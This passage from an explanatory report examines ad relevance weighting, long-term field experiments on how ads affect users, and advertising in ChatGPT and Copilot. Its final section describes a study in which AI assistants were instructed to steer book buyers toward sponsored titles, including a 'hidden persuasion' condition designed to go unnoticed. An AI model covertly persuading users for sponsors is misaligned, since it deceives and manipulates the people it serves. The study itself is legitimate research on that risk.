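In the model, a platform can also help users by showing fewer ads. Suppose there is one position and one advertiser, whose chance of meeting a user's need is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the effort of clicking is spread evenly across users over the same range. If the search engine always shows the ad, half of users click and half of those find what they need, so the ad helps in 25% of searches. If a minimum bid excludes the worst third of ads, the rest meet the user's need in 67% of clicks. Two-thirds of users now click when they see an ad, and ads help in about 30% of all searches, including those that show no ad.

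A minimum bid has this effect because advertisers in the model earn money only by meeting users' needs, so those with better ads bid more. A minimum bid would not exclude a misleading advertiser that profits from disappointed visitors. The result for total welfare is less general than the result for users. With some other distributions of click costs, a minimum bid reduces total welfare, because users who click less do not consider the profits advertisers lose.

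In the same model, there are two reasons to be wary of weighting by clicks. Suppose some advertisers are specialists that appeal to a quarter of users and always meet those users' needs, while others are generalists that appeal to everyone but meet a user's needs a third of the time. A weight of 1 favours the generalists, because each helps a third of users instead of a quarter. On a page with many ads, either kind would meet nearly everyone's needs, but users would need about three clicks with generalists and one with specialists.

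Weighting by clicks also encourages vague or misleading text, such as B's headline. Athey and Ellison prove that advertisers who gain even slightly from useless clicks make their ads as broad as possible when the weight is 1, but make them precise when the search engine ranks by bid alone. Charging per sale doesn't solve the problem if the ranking also rewards a high sales rate.

They suggest making the price per click fall less than proportionally as an ad's CTR rises. A relevance weight below 1 does this, so their argument supports a lower weight, the opposite of what Linden and colleagues recommended. They also suggest including other signs of relevance in the price, such as how many users return to the search page immediately. This would bring the auction closer to charging each ad for the harm it does.

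### A higher weight, a charge or fewer ads

The case for a weight above 1 depends on how harm differs between ads. Suppose every unclicked showing of any ad does the same harm. Users leave A's ad unclicked 98% of the time and B's 95% of the time, so the two ads do almost equal harm. In the earlier example where A bids $12, its ad is worth 14 cents more per showing than B's. Choosing B would be justified only if each unclicked showing did at least $4.67 of harm, and at that level neither ad would be worth showing.

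With these CTRs, harm of this kind can justify choosing B over A only if A's expected payment is at most about 3% higher than B's. If the gap is wider, any harm large enough to close it would also rule out showing either ad. So if all unclicked ads do equal harm, the trust externality is mainly an argument for showing fewer ads.

The harm ads do is a reason to favour relevant ones if an irrelevant ad does more damage each time a user sees it and doesn't click. This is plausible, since someone looking for a hotel in Lisbon may ignore one hotel ad without losing interest in ads, but may start ignoring all ads after seeing several for car insurance. Even then, a higher weight is a poor substitute for a charge. At a weight of 2, doubling every bid also doubles the extra payment an advertiser would need to offer to overcome a low CTR, as if ads did twice as much harm whenever advertisers bid twice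 as much. Some increase with bids may be reasonable, and Engel and Chickering let a platform give up more revenue for users when more money is at stake, but a weight of 2 imposes that increase on every query.

In theory, the best response to the externality is to charge each ad for the harm it does, even if that leaves some positions empty. If a platform cannot estimate the harm in dollars, or if much of it falls on users, a relevance threshold combined with a weight of about 1 is easier to defend than a higher weight. The right charge or threshold depends on how much future attention one poor ad destroys, which has to be measured on real users.

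## Field experiments on what ads do to users over time

Google has measured how the ads people see affect their later willingness to click, which Linden and colleagues had to assume. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found that people who had seen or clicked poor ads on Google search became less likely to click on ads, and that good ads had the opposite effect. Long experiments at other companies also found effects that grew over months, but most changed the number of ads rather than their relevance. No comparable experiment on an AI assistant appears to be public.

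### How Google isolated what users had learned

Suppose a search engine shows one group of users worse ads for several months, and this group clicks 20% fewer ads than a control group. Part of the gap is the direct effect of worse ads. The rest is the trust externality, which exists because users have learned to expect bad ads. In the blog post *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), the Google researchers explain that the learned effect is often much smaller than the direct one. Seasonal changes and routine updates to the ad system can shift the direct effect enough to hide the learned effect, and the researchers found it practically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model.

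They changed the design of the experiment instead:

1. Both groups see the same ads, to check that they click equally often.
2. For several months, one group sees the usual ads and the other sees the changed ads. Google keeps each browser in its group by means of a cookie, a small file that a website leaves in the browser.
3. Both groups see the same ads again. Any remaining difference in clicking comes from what they saw earlier.

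If the control group clicks 5% of the ads in the last step and the other group clicks 4.8%, the earlier ads reduced the other group's clicks by 4%. The rest of the 20% gap came from the ads themselves. Because the last step counts clicks on all search ads, the 4% includes clicks lost by advertisers who did not run the poor ads.

With this design, Google couldn't measure the effect until the months of changed ads were over, so it added a group whose members changed every day. Each day, it picked a new random set of browsers from a large pool that normally saw the usual ads, and showed them the changed ads for that day only. This group and the long-term group saw the same kind of ads each day and differed only in what they had seen before, so Google could compare them to measure how users were learning while the experiment was still running. According to *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper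 on experiments at Microsoft, this approach became the basis of the industry's method for measuring how users learn.

Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that measurement problems can account for more of a long-term result than the change being tested. At Google, for example, people who delete their cookies drop out of their experimental group, so the browsers that remain may not be typical. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that such a bias would not explain why the quality of the ads people saw earlier predicts how their clicking changes. They also found that larger changes to the ads had larger effects.

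### What Google found

Google tracked how users responded to ten changes in the ranking and number of its search ads. After each one, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. One learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. If half of the eventual change in willingness to click appeared within 30 days, three-quarters would appear within 60 days and seven-eighths within 90, but a two-week test would catch only 28%. Google's studies typically ran for about three months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.

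Ad relevance and landing page quality largely determined whether people later clicked on more ads or fewer. A model based on these two measures could predict how users would respond to many kinds of changes in the ad system. This is the best available support for Linden and colleagues' argument. However, the model is based on few data points, because each one required a three-month study, and several studies tested similar changes.

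The number of ads and their quality are also hard to separate. In *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the Google paper, Linden points out that a search engine showing more ads has to use worse ones, so an experiment that adds ads usually also lowers their average relevance. Google's model attributes users' response to quality, whichever way the quality changed.

Google acted on the results twice. In 2011, it changed its ranking formula to include the long-term effect of showing each ad, with more emphasis on whether users were satisfied after clicking. This change is closer to the harm charge that Abrams and Schwarz proposed than to a higher relevance weight.

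Later, Google cut the number of search ads on phones by about half over two years. It introduced one of these cuts to a further 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks. In each group, the click-through rate rose at once because the remaining ads were better, then kept rising as users learned to expect better ads. In *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, Gwern reads Google's graph as showing a total rise of at most about 20%, so the part due to learning was smaller than that. The 2009 simulation assumed a 20% loss from learning alone, though for a change in ranking rather than in the number of ads.

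Google estimated that showing fewer ads on phones would increase its revenue in the long run. Gwern infers that the cuts must also have made people search far more, perhaps by 50% to 70%, because half as many ads with a 20% higher click-through rate would otherwise bring in 40% fewer clicks. But the graph covers only one of several cuts. If that cut removed 15% of ads and raised the click-through rate by 18%, clicks would stay about the same without any extra searches.

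Google also found no statistically significant learned effect on how many people used its search engine or how many tasks each person used it for. People who lost interest in the ads apparently kept searching, as Linden and colleagues had assumed. Gwern quotes a footnote in which the Google researchers suggest that their focus on quality may explain the lack of an effect, and add that ads on other sites can affect overall use of the site.

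The recovery on phones affects how large a harm charge should be. In the earlier example, a permanent 0.1% fall in one user's willingness to click did 1 cent of harm. If the loss instead halved every 30 days, and the user's $10 of ad revenue came in evenly over three years, the harm would be about 0.04 cents. An effect that lasts for months can still be worth preventing, but it justifies a much smaller charge than a permanent effect does.

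### More ads on Pandora

Pandora, an American music streaming service, ran a longer experiment from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers about 34 million listeners. Nine groups of about 1.8 million people each had three, four or six ad breaks an hour on the mobile app, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. A control group of 18 million kept the usual schedule. Some breaks stayed empty because there was no suitable ad, so the nine groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour, compared with 3.6 in the control group.

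After 21 months, each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by 2.1%. People who heard the most ads listened 2.9% less than the control group, and those who heard the fewest listened 1.8% more. These gaps kept growing for 12 to 15 months, and the final effect was about three times what a one-month test would have shown. A second Pandora experiment, in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, varied the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months, and listening again took more than a year to settle.

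About 40% of the lost listening came from people who had stopped using Pandora by the last month, and another 42% from people who used it on fewer days. Audio ads are harder to avoid than search ads, which may explain why people listened less. More ads also led more people to buy an ad-free subscription for $4.99 a month.

The loss in listening was real and built up slowly, but it was small compared with the increase in ads. The group with the most ads heard 38% more ads per hour and listened 2.9% less, so it still heard about a third more ads in total. Unless ad prices fell sharply, Pandora would have earned more from advertising by adding ads, even after 21 months. A platform would therefore not necessarily gain by preventing a lasting loss in use.

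### Ads and no ads on Facebook

Since 2013, Facebook has shown a random 0.5% of its users no ads in the newsfeed, its main page of posts. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. In 2022, they asked 53,083 users in 13 countries whether they would stop using Facebook for a month in exchange for an amount between $5 and $100, and some of those who said yes later received a real offer.

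The median user wanted $31.04 in the group with ads and $31.95 in the group without them. The difference of about 90 cents was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with ads lowering Facebook's monthly value to the median user by as much as $3.06 or raising it by as much as $1.25. Facebook earned an average of $3.18 per user per month worldwide in early 2022, so even a small percentage loss in value could be large compared with ad revenue.

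Users with ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. This doesn't necessarily mean they were less satisfied, because an ad may send someone to another website or take the place of a more absorbing post. People who strongly disliked ads might have left before the survey, but accounts in the group with ads were slightly older on average, and adjusting for account age hardly changed the results. Five of the seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research.

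This result may not weaken the case for a trust externality, because Facebook already adjusts advertisers' bids by how likely users are to engage with each ad. The experiment doesn't show whether users would have valued the service less if Facebook had ranked ads by bid alone. It also can't show whether people learn from bad ads to ignore good ones, because one group saw no ads and the researchers did not measure attention to ads. Facebook could find out more by showing both groups the same ads for a few weeks, as Google did.

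### Evidence on relevance alone

LinkedIn came closest to changing the number of ads while keeping their relevance steady. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, describe an experiment of about three months with roughly a million members in each long-term group. The usual feed had one ad for every six items, and other groups saw one in three or one in nine. LinkedIn used a relevance model to keep ad quality about the same, but more ads still led people to use the feed less. People therefore seem to respond to the number of ads as well as to their quality.

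More advertising does not always drive people away. Goli and colleagues cite work by Sahni and Zhang in which people used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent, possibly because the ads gave them useful information. They also cite Goldstein and colleagues, who found that annoying display ads can cost a publisher more than they earn. That study compared kinds of ads rather than numbers of ads, and it measured immediate costs but not whether people later ignored other ads.

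The long-term evidence on the relevance of ordinary content is better. Sigerson and colleagues, who gathered the views of experts from 15 online platforms, describe an experiment in which Microsoft's Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant. People first worked harder to find what they needed, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. In another experiment, Facebook removed some of the rules that lower the ranking of poor content for a random group of users. The rules against clickbait and pages full of ads mattered most. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

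The experts agreed that the short-run and long-run effects of a change rarely have opposite signs, but changes to content quality and relevance are among the exceptions. A short test of a relevance weight may therefore favour the ranking that does more harm later.

The table compares the main experiments with the premises of the argument for ranking by relevance.

| Service | What the experiment changed | What it supports |
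|---|---|---|
| Google search | Ranking and number of ads | Users notice poor ads and discount later ones, and the loss lasts for months and reaches other advertisers |
| Pandora | Number of ads | The loss lasts, and other advertisers lose listeners |
| LinkedIn | Number of ads, at similar relevance | Users react to the number of ads, which is not one of the premises |
| Facebook | Ads or no ads | No premise directly, since it did not compare good and bad ads |
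| Bing | Relevance of search results | Users notice irrelevance and lose confidence, but in the results rather than in ads |

None of these experiments shows that the ads a platform ranks higher are better for users. Google's findings suggest that click-through rate alone is not a good enough measure, since the page behind the ad also affects how often users click ads later. But even a page that leaves people satisfied may sell them something worse than they could have found elsewhere.

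### The missing experiment on AI assistants

The closest public test was in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether a conversation is suitable for ads and, if so, chooses three. In a 20-day experiment, the system raised revenue per thousand by 22% and ad coverage by 74%. The paper does not report whether people trusted Copilot less or used it less afterwards. On the example curve above, users would have learned only 37% of what they eventually learn within 20 days, and the experiment had no final period in which both groups saw the same ads.

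The experiment also changed the number of ads and their relevance together. In offline tests, the new system's ads were about 80% more relevant than the old system's, which could increase attention to ads, while the wider coverage could reduce it. Training penalizes the system twice as much for showing an ad at the wrong moment as for missing a good opportunity, partly because a badly placed ad may damage trust. The designers chose this ratio, and the experiment did not measure how badly placed ads affect trust.

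Longer tests are practical. Over 153 days, *Selling in the Wild* (2026) randomly assigned visitors on 100 shopping sites to an AI sales agent, another agent or no agent. However, it measured sales, and the agents sold each site's own products rather than promoting outside advertisers. In the experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), an assistant did promote sponsored products, but each participant chose only one book, so there was no time for a lasting effect to appear.

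For separate ads, an assistant company could use Google's design almost unchanged. It could give random groups of users different ad relevance thresholds for several months while keeping the number of ads the same. It could then show everyone the same ads and compare how often each group clicked. It could also check whether each group still asked as many questions and followed as many unpaid recommendations, which would show whether irrelevant ads had reduced trust in the assistant as well as attention to ads.

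This works because users can tell which items are ads, form an opinion of them as a group and act on it by clicking less. Many users may not form such an opinion of in-answer ads. If one user in ten recognises paid recommendations and then follows the assistant's suggestions 20% less often, the company would see a fall of only 2% across all users. The other nine might be getting equally bad advice, but the measured harm would not include them because their behaviour would not change.

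The Bing experiment suggests that people may come back less often if answers become noticeably worse, even if they don't know why. But paid recommendations can also harm people without their noticing. A hotel that paid to be recommended can be pleasant and still cost more than a better one nearby that the guest never hears about. To detect this harm, researchers would have to compare the price and quality of what people chose with what they would have chosen if the same assistant had not been paid for its recommendations.

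## ChatGPT's labelled ads below the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. The ads are labelled and appear below the answer, separate from it, so users can skip them as they would on a search page. The trust argument should therefore apply to ChatGPT if it applies to any AI assistant. OpenAI ranks ads partly by relevance, but it has not published how much relevance counts or whether users are learning to ignore the ads.

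### Who sees the ads

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) set out the original rules. Only logged-in adults on the Free plan and Go, a low-cost subscription, would see ads. Free users could turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI excluded accounts it believed belonged to people under 18 and kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics.

OpenAI has since relaxed some of these limits. The Keyword reports that logged-out users also see ads, which the system matches only to their current question. According to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, by August OpenAI allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March.

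Each ad includes the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link. Users can dismiss an ad, find out why they are seeing it, or turn off personalization.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 31, 2026) reported tens of thousands of advertisers, ads in more than 40 countries, and ad revenue running at $1 billion a year. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so that revenue comes to roughly 8 cents per user per month, compared with the $3.18 Facebook earned in early 2022. Many ChatGPT users see no ads, which explains part of the gap. By late October, the ads had reached 89 countries.

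### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI described its ad system in October 2026. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and coordinates the rest of the process. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the main steps:

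1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
2. It searches an index for ads with a similar meaning.
3. A language model reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
4. Separate checks assess each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Other filters apply targeting and policy rules, manage advertisers' budgets and remove duplicates.
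5. An auction tool, rather than the language model, decides which ad wins and what it costs.
6. A final check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

A different model then writes a neutral introduction to the ad. The ad system runs on separate models and code from those that produce the answer, so a fault in it does not delay the answer.

Advertisers have less control in ChatGPT than in a keyword auction, where a travel agent can choose to bid on "Hawaii". They instead give OpenAI "context hints", which describe the conversations or topics where their product might be relevant. OpenAI's models decide which conversations fit. Advertisers cannot see the conversations in which their ads appeared, so even a careful advertiser may annoy users without knowing it. OpenAI therefore has to prevent most bad matches itself.

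The checks before and after the auction can leave the space below an answer empty, which a relevance weight cannot do. OpenAI has not published how relevant an ad must be to pass these checks.

### An auction with an unknown weight

OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes "a relevance-weighted, second-price auction" that aims to maximize value for both advertisers and users. Advertisers can bid for clicks or impressions, and OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. Another version of the page adds automatic bidding and image carousels but omits the sentence about the auction. OpenAI may have changed the auction or just shortened the page.

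An auction can be called "relevance-weighted" at almost any weight above 0, even though the choice of weight can change who wins. In the first example with advertisers A and B, A would win at a weight of 0.5 and B at a weight of 2.

Even the exact weight would be hard to interpret without the scale OpenAI uses to measure relevance. Suppose the system scores topical fit from 0 to 1 and gives a well-matched ad 0.8 and a poorly matched one 0.4. At a weight of 1, the poor match wins if its advertiser bids more than twice as much. If the system used click-through rate instead, and the poor match's rate were a tenth of the good match's, its advertiser would have to bid more than ten times as much.

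OpenAI says it selects ads based on "expected relevance and outcomes", using the conversation, the ad's text, its landing page and the advertiser's hints. It does not say whether "outcomes" means clicks, purchases or satisfied users, or how it measures value to users. It also does not say whether its ad score includes a penalty for lasting harm, as Google's has since 2011.

In February, OpenAI wrote that if several advertisers were available, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat. Taken literally, this means bids had no effect on which ad came first. That is hard to reconcile with the later description of an auction, so the statement was probably a simplification, or the system has changed.

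Microsoft's researchers have published more about Copilot. Zuo and colleagues trained its relevance model on conversations and ads that people had labelled according to written guidelines. They began with 32,000 examples and removed those where a model's reasoning did not match the human label. After the first round of training, the model accepted too many irrelevant ads. A second round reduced these false positives by 12.7%, while the share of relevant ads it accepted fell by only 0.8%. The researchers preferred to lose some relevant ads because they thought showing an irrelevant one would disrupt the conversation more than leaving out a relevant one. OpenAI may make a similar choice, but outsiders can judge this only from the ads that appear.

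### Ads that do not fit the question

The best evidence on relevance is Deda (2026), *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by SE Ranking, which sells search-tracking tools. On July 23, SE Ranking collected ChatGPT's answers to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States across 20 subject areas. Ads appeared below 25.94% of the answers, never more than one per answer.

To find irrelevant ads, SE Ranking computed how similar in meaning each ad was to its prompt, then shuffled the ads among the prompts to see how much similarity arises by chance. Of the ads ChatGPT showed, 14.35% were no closer to their prompts than randomly paired ads usually are, or about one off-topic ad per 27 commercial prompts.

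| Subject | Share of ads off-topic |
|---|---|
| Pets | 2.6% |
| Travel | 4% |
| Healthcare | 5% |
| Relationships | 51.1% |
| News and politics | 54.2% |

Someone looking for dating apps for a serious relationship got an ad for Quince, which sells clothes and jewellery. A prompt about subscribing to a newspaper led to an ad for a Texas electricity company. The most frequent advertiser in news and politics was Stannp, a direct mail service, probably because many prompts mentioned newspaper or newsletter subscriptions.

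The 14.35% figure is approximate because a similarity score can be low for a useful ad that is worded differently from the prompt, and high for a useless one with similar wording. SE Ranking's staff checked a sample by hand and found more ads that had passed the test but did not suit the request, so they think the true rate is somewhat higher.

Personalization could cause the opposite error. ChatGPT may match ads to past chats as well as the current one, so an ad that looks off-topic may still suit the user. Someone who spent last week planning a move to Texas might welcome an electricity ad while looking for a local newspaper. SE Ranking does not say whether its accounts had any chat history. Personalization cannot explain the mismatches if they had none. A history of thousands of test prompts might explain some mismatches, but we could infer little from that about ordinary users.

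ChatGPT's healthcare ads mostly matched their topics, but they appeared on 28.69% of healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search service. That frequency does not prove that OpenAI broke its own rules, because the prompts were commercial and the rules were changing. But it does show that matching ads to topics is different from being cautious about sensitive subjects.

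Off-topic ads may result from weak competition rather than a low relevance weight. SE Ranking found only 1,159 advertisers, and one of them, Hungryroot, accounted for almost 80% of food and drink ads. If only one advertiser reaches the auction for a newspaper query, it wins whatever the relevance weight. Raising the weight would help only if a more relevant ad were also in the auction. Otherwise, OpenAI would need a stricter relevance threshold, which would leave more answers without an ad.

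### How often ads appear, and to whom

Estimates of how often ads appear vary widely, partly because companies tested different prompts:

| Source | Period in 2026 | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* | May 21 to June 8 | Ads in one of eight responses to over 401,000 prompts |
| Writesonic (2026) | May 26 | A jump from 0.03% to 14.12% of tracked responses, and to 47.7% in the US |
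| Deda | July 23 | Ads on 25.94% of US commercial prompts |
| Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* | September | Ads in 47% of chats about video games |

The first three figures come from companies that sell AI marketing or tracking services, and their prompts reflect what brands care about. Most people also ask ChatGPT about things that no one advertises, so they probably see ads less often. Writesonic's jump may not apply to ordinary users either. OpenAI at first showed ads only to logged-in users, so a change in which sessions qualified could have produced the jump in automated tests.

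*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published on August 5 by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, examines who receives the ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the four academics created 91 accounts that simulated people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads, about three per hundred conversations.

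Accounts with lower simulated incomes were more likely to get ads. The odds of getting one fell by 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income, so an increase of $20,000 would cut the odds by about a third. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but they warned that their sample was too small to settle the question. They could not tell whether the income pattern came from advertisers' targeting, differences between the conversations or something else in the system. Three of them wrote about the subject again in October in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an article for the Brookings Institution.

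The audit did not measure whether ads were relevant or affected trust. Its income finding still matters for the trust argument because it suggests who would be harmed by poor ads. People with less money are also less able to pay for an ad-free plan.

### What "no impact" on trust could mean

On March 26, OpenAI wrote that it was seeing "no impact on consumer trust metrics", low dismissal rates and steady improvement in ad relevance. It used these results to justify expanding to other countries. On August 31, it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". It published no definitions or data with either statement.

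"Trust metrics" could mean answers to a survey, how often people return, or how often they follow ChatGPT's advice. OpenAI does not say whether it compared users with a random group who saw no ads, or how small a change it could have detected. The March statement came 45 days into the test. At the learning rate in the earlier example, even people who saw ads from the first day would by then have shown only 65% of the eventual change in their behaviour.

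A low dismissal rate can mean that people like the ads, or that they have learned to skip the space below the answer and so have no reason to close them.

Users can become less attentive to ads without trusting the assistant less, much as Google's users kept searching after they lost interest in its ads. OpenAI's statement could therefore be accurate even if irrelevant ads were reducing clicks on every other advertiser's ads. Ruling out that effect would take an experiment like Google's.

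Surveys suggest that ads may reduce trust, but surveys are not strong evidence of how people behave. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* cites an Ipsos survey in which nearly two-thirds of US adults said ads in AI search made them trust the results less. People often object to ads in surveys and then keep using the services that carry them. The survey also asked about AI search in general and did not separate relevant ads from irrelevant ones.

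Making ads more relevant can create a different trust problem. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI on the day the ads launched, warned about the use of what she called "an archive of human candor". Advertisers do not see users' conversations, but OpenAI's systems have to process them to find suitable ads. The 2009 model leaves this problem out because it assumes that more relevant ads always make users more willing to look. In ChatGPT, an ad that closely fits something a user mentioned weeks ago may be useful and still make that user more guarded. OpenAI's personalization controls reduce this problem for people who use them, but probably make the ads less relevant.

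### Whether ads affect the answers

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The ad auction takes place outside the model that writes the answer, which supports this promise.

SE Ranking's data are also consistent with ads not influencing ChatGPT's answers. The answer cited the advertiser's website in only 3.63% of cases and mentioned the brand in 4.44%. If advertisers were paying to appear in answers, these figures might be higher. But they don't rule out influence, because some advertisers would deserve a mention anyway and others might benefit if the answer left out a rival. A proper test would compare answers to the same questions with the ad system on and off.

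Even that test would miss influence during training, because OpenAI could keep the two systems apart and still train its main model to encourage conversations that attract ads. No public evidence shows that it has done so, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users cannot check, because they have no access to the training data or methods. Sceptical users also have less to compare a single written answer with than they would on a search page, where they can look through the other results.

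### How close this is to a search page

John Battelle, a writer on the search industry, thought the launch resembled Google's first ads 25 years earlier. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), he called ChatGPT's ads "harmless enough" but expected them to become far more sophisticated.

ChatGPT's standard ads share the features of a search page that matter most to the 2009 argument. Users can tell the ads from the answer, as the August audit also found, and can ignore them without giving up the answer. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or optimize for results such as purchases, so they generally lose little when people look at an ad and find nothing useful.

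The main difference from the 2009 simulation is that each answer has room for only one ad. An irrelevant ad therefore has no better ad beside it, which could make users stop looking at the ad space sooner. But most answers carry no ad, so users have fewer chances to learn that the ads are poor.

A single ad position also makes bidding simpler. An advertiser can't bid less to win a cheaper position, so in any single auction it has no reason to bid below what a click is worth to it.

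Clicks are no better a guide to benefit in ChatGPT than on a search page. SE Ranking ran its own ChatGPT ads for about two weeks and got 1,263 clicks from more than 97,000 showings, a CTR of 1.3%, but very few sign-ups. A system that ranked ads by CTR would still have counted those clicks as a success. SE Ranking's staff suspected that their most likely customers paid for plans without ads.

### Pressure to show more ads

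OpenAI's revenue goals give it a reason to fill more of the empty space. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports targets of $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. If revenue never exceeded the August pace earlier in the year, ads had brought in at most about $560 million by the end of August. To reach its 2026 target, OpenAI would then need more than $1.9 billion in four months, nearly six times the August pace.

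Higher prices may not be enough to close that gap. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about 26 cents to give advertisers the same return as Google, and that one known account paid $1.72. Unless the visits become more valuable, advertisers may resist paying more for them, and OpenAI would then have to match ads better or show more of them.

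Magnite and PubMatic are already helping OpenAI sell unused ad space in ChatGPT. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can set budgets, place bids and upload ads through the two companies' software. In May, OpenAI said its own system "controls all delivery decisions" when it works with similar partners, so these deals don't necessarily bypass its relevance checks.

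Whether additional ads help users depends on why the space was empty. If no suitable advertiser had joined, more bidders could replace an off-topic ad with a good one, especially in subjects such as news. If the system had left the space empty because no ad was relevant enough, filling it would mean showing less relevant ads. SE Ranking could test this by repeating its study and checking whether the mismatch rate falls as the number of ads rises.

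OpenAI is also testing placements with several advertisers, as MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports. These would look more like a search page and give users a choice, but neighbouring ads would again compete for attention.

### Formats that blur the boundary

In October, OpenAI introduced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates the format with a grocery company's products, and *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes it as advertising during processing time. The ad is still separate from the answer, but it is harder to ignore when there is nothing else to look at. Pandora's listeners could not easily skip audio ads either, and hearing more of them led them to listen less. OpenAI should therefore track whether this format makes people use ChatGPT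 less, as well as whether clicks fall.

A model writes an introduction for each ad. A sentence explaining why the ad is there could help users decide quickly whether to ignore it, but it could also make a weak match seem sensible. For example, a fluent sentence about reaching readers by post could hide the fact that a direct-mail service has little to offer someone who wants a newspaper. Users may also mistake the introduction for ChatGPT's own opinion, since it appears a few lines below the answer and is written in similar prose. OpenAI calls the introductions neutral but has not published a standard for neutrality or a test of how users understand them.

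Copilot has a similar feature. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Microsoft uses an "ad voice" to explain how an ad relates to the conversation. In some countries, Google goes further by placing ads within its AI Overviews (the written summaries at the top of its search results) as well as above and below them.

OpenAI may also change its ad formats. In August, it said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. One such way would be a sponsored agent, a chatbot that represents an advertiser inside the assistant. A user could ask a hotel's agent about rooms and prices instead of clicking through to the hotel's website.

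Such an agent could follow OpenAI's principle, since the advertiser's chatbot would not change ChatGPT's own answer. But it would need clearer labelling than a card below an answer, which a user can recognise at a glance. After ten questions, a user might forget that the helpful replies come from the hotel. The usual measures would also be hard to interpret, because a long conversation could mean that the agent was useful or that it kept the customer from looking elsewhere.

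## Two experiments with ads inside the assistant's answer

OpenAI keeps ads out of ChatGPT's answers. Two groups of researchers studied the effects of putting promotion inside the answer by building chatbots that recommended particular products as part of their advice. Most people who used them did not recognise the promotion. In the larger study, the promotion changed what many people chose without making them less satisfied. In the smaller one, ad labels seemed to make people warier of the chatbot, but about half of those who received labels did not notice them.

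### A bookshop with random sponsors

In the experiments described in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. No publisher paid for promotion. The researchers picked a random fifth of the books that each person saw and treated them as sponsored. They compared five versions of the shop:

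1. Search placement: a search page listed ten books at a time and put two sponsored ones first, without labels.
2. Chat placement: an assistant suggested books in sets of five and put the sponsored one first, but described all five neutrally.
3. Persuasion: the assistant had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored book.
4. Labelled persuasion: the assistant had the same instructions, but the researchers warned people that it would promote some books and marked those books "Sponsored".
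5. Hidden persuasion: the assistant had instructions to steer people without letting them notice.

In the chat versions, each person used one of five leading models of early 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. The choice of model made no significant difference within any version.

The assistant drew each set of five from the books that best matched the person's request, and any of the five could be the sponsored one. Sponsored books were therefore as relevant as the others, on average. The experiment measures the effect of promoting books that fit the request, so it can't show how people react to irrelevant ads.

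### Persuasion mattered more than placement

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

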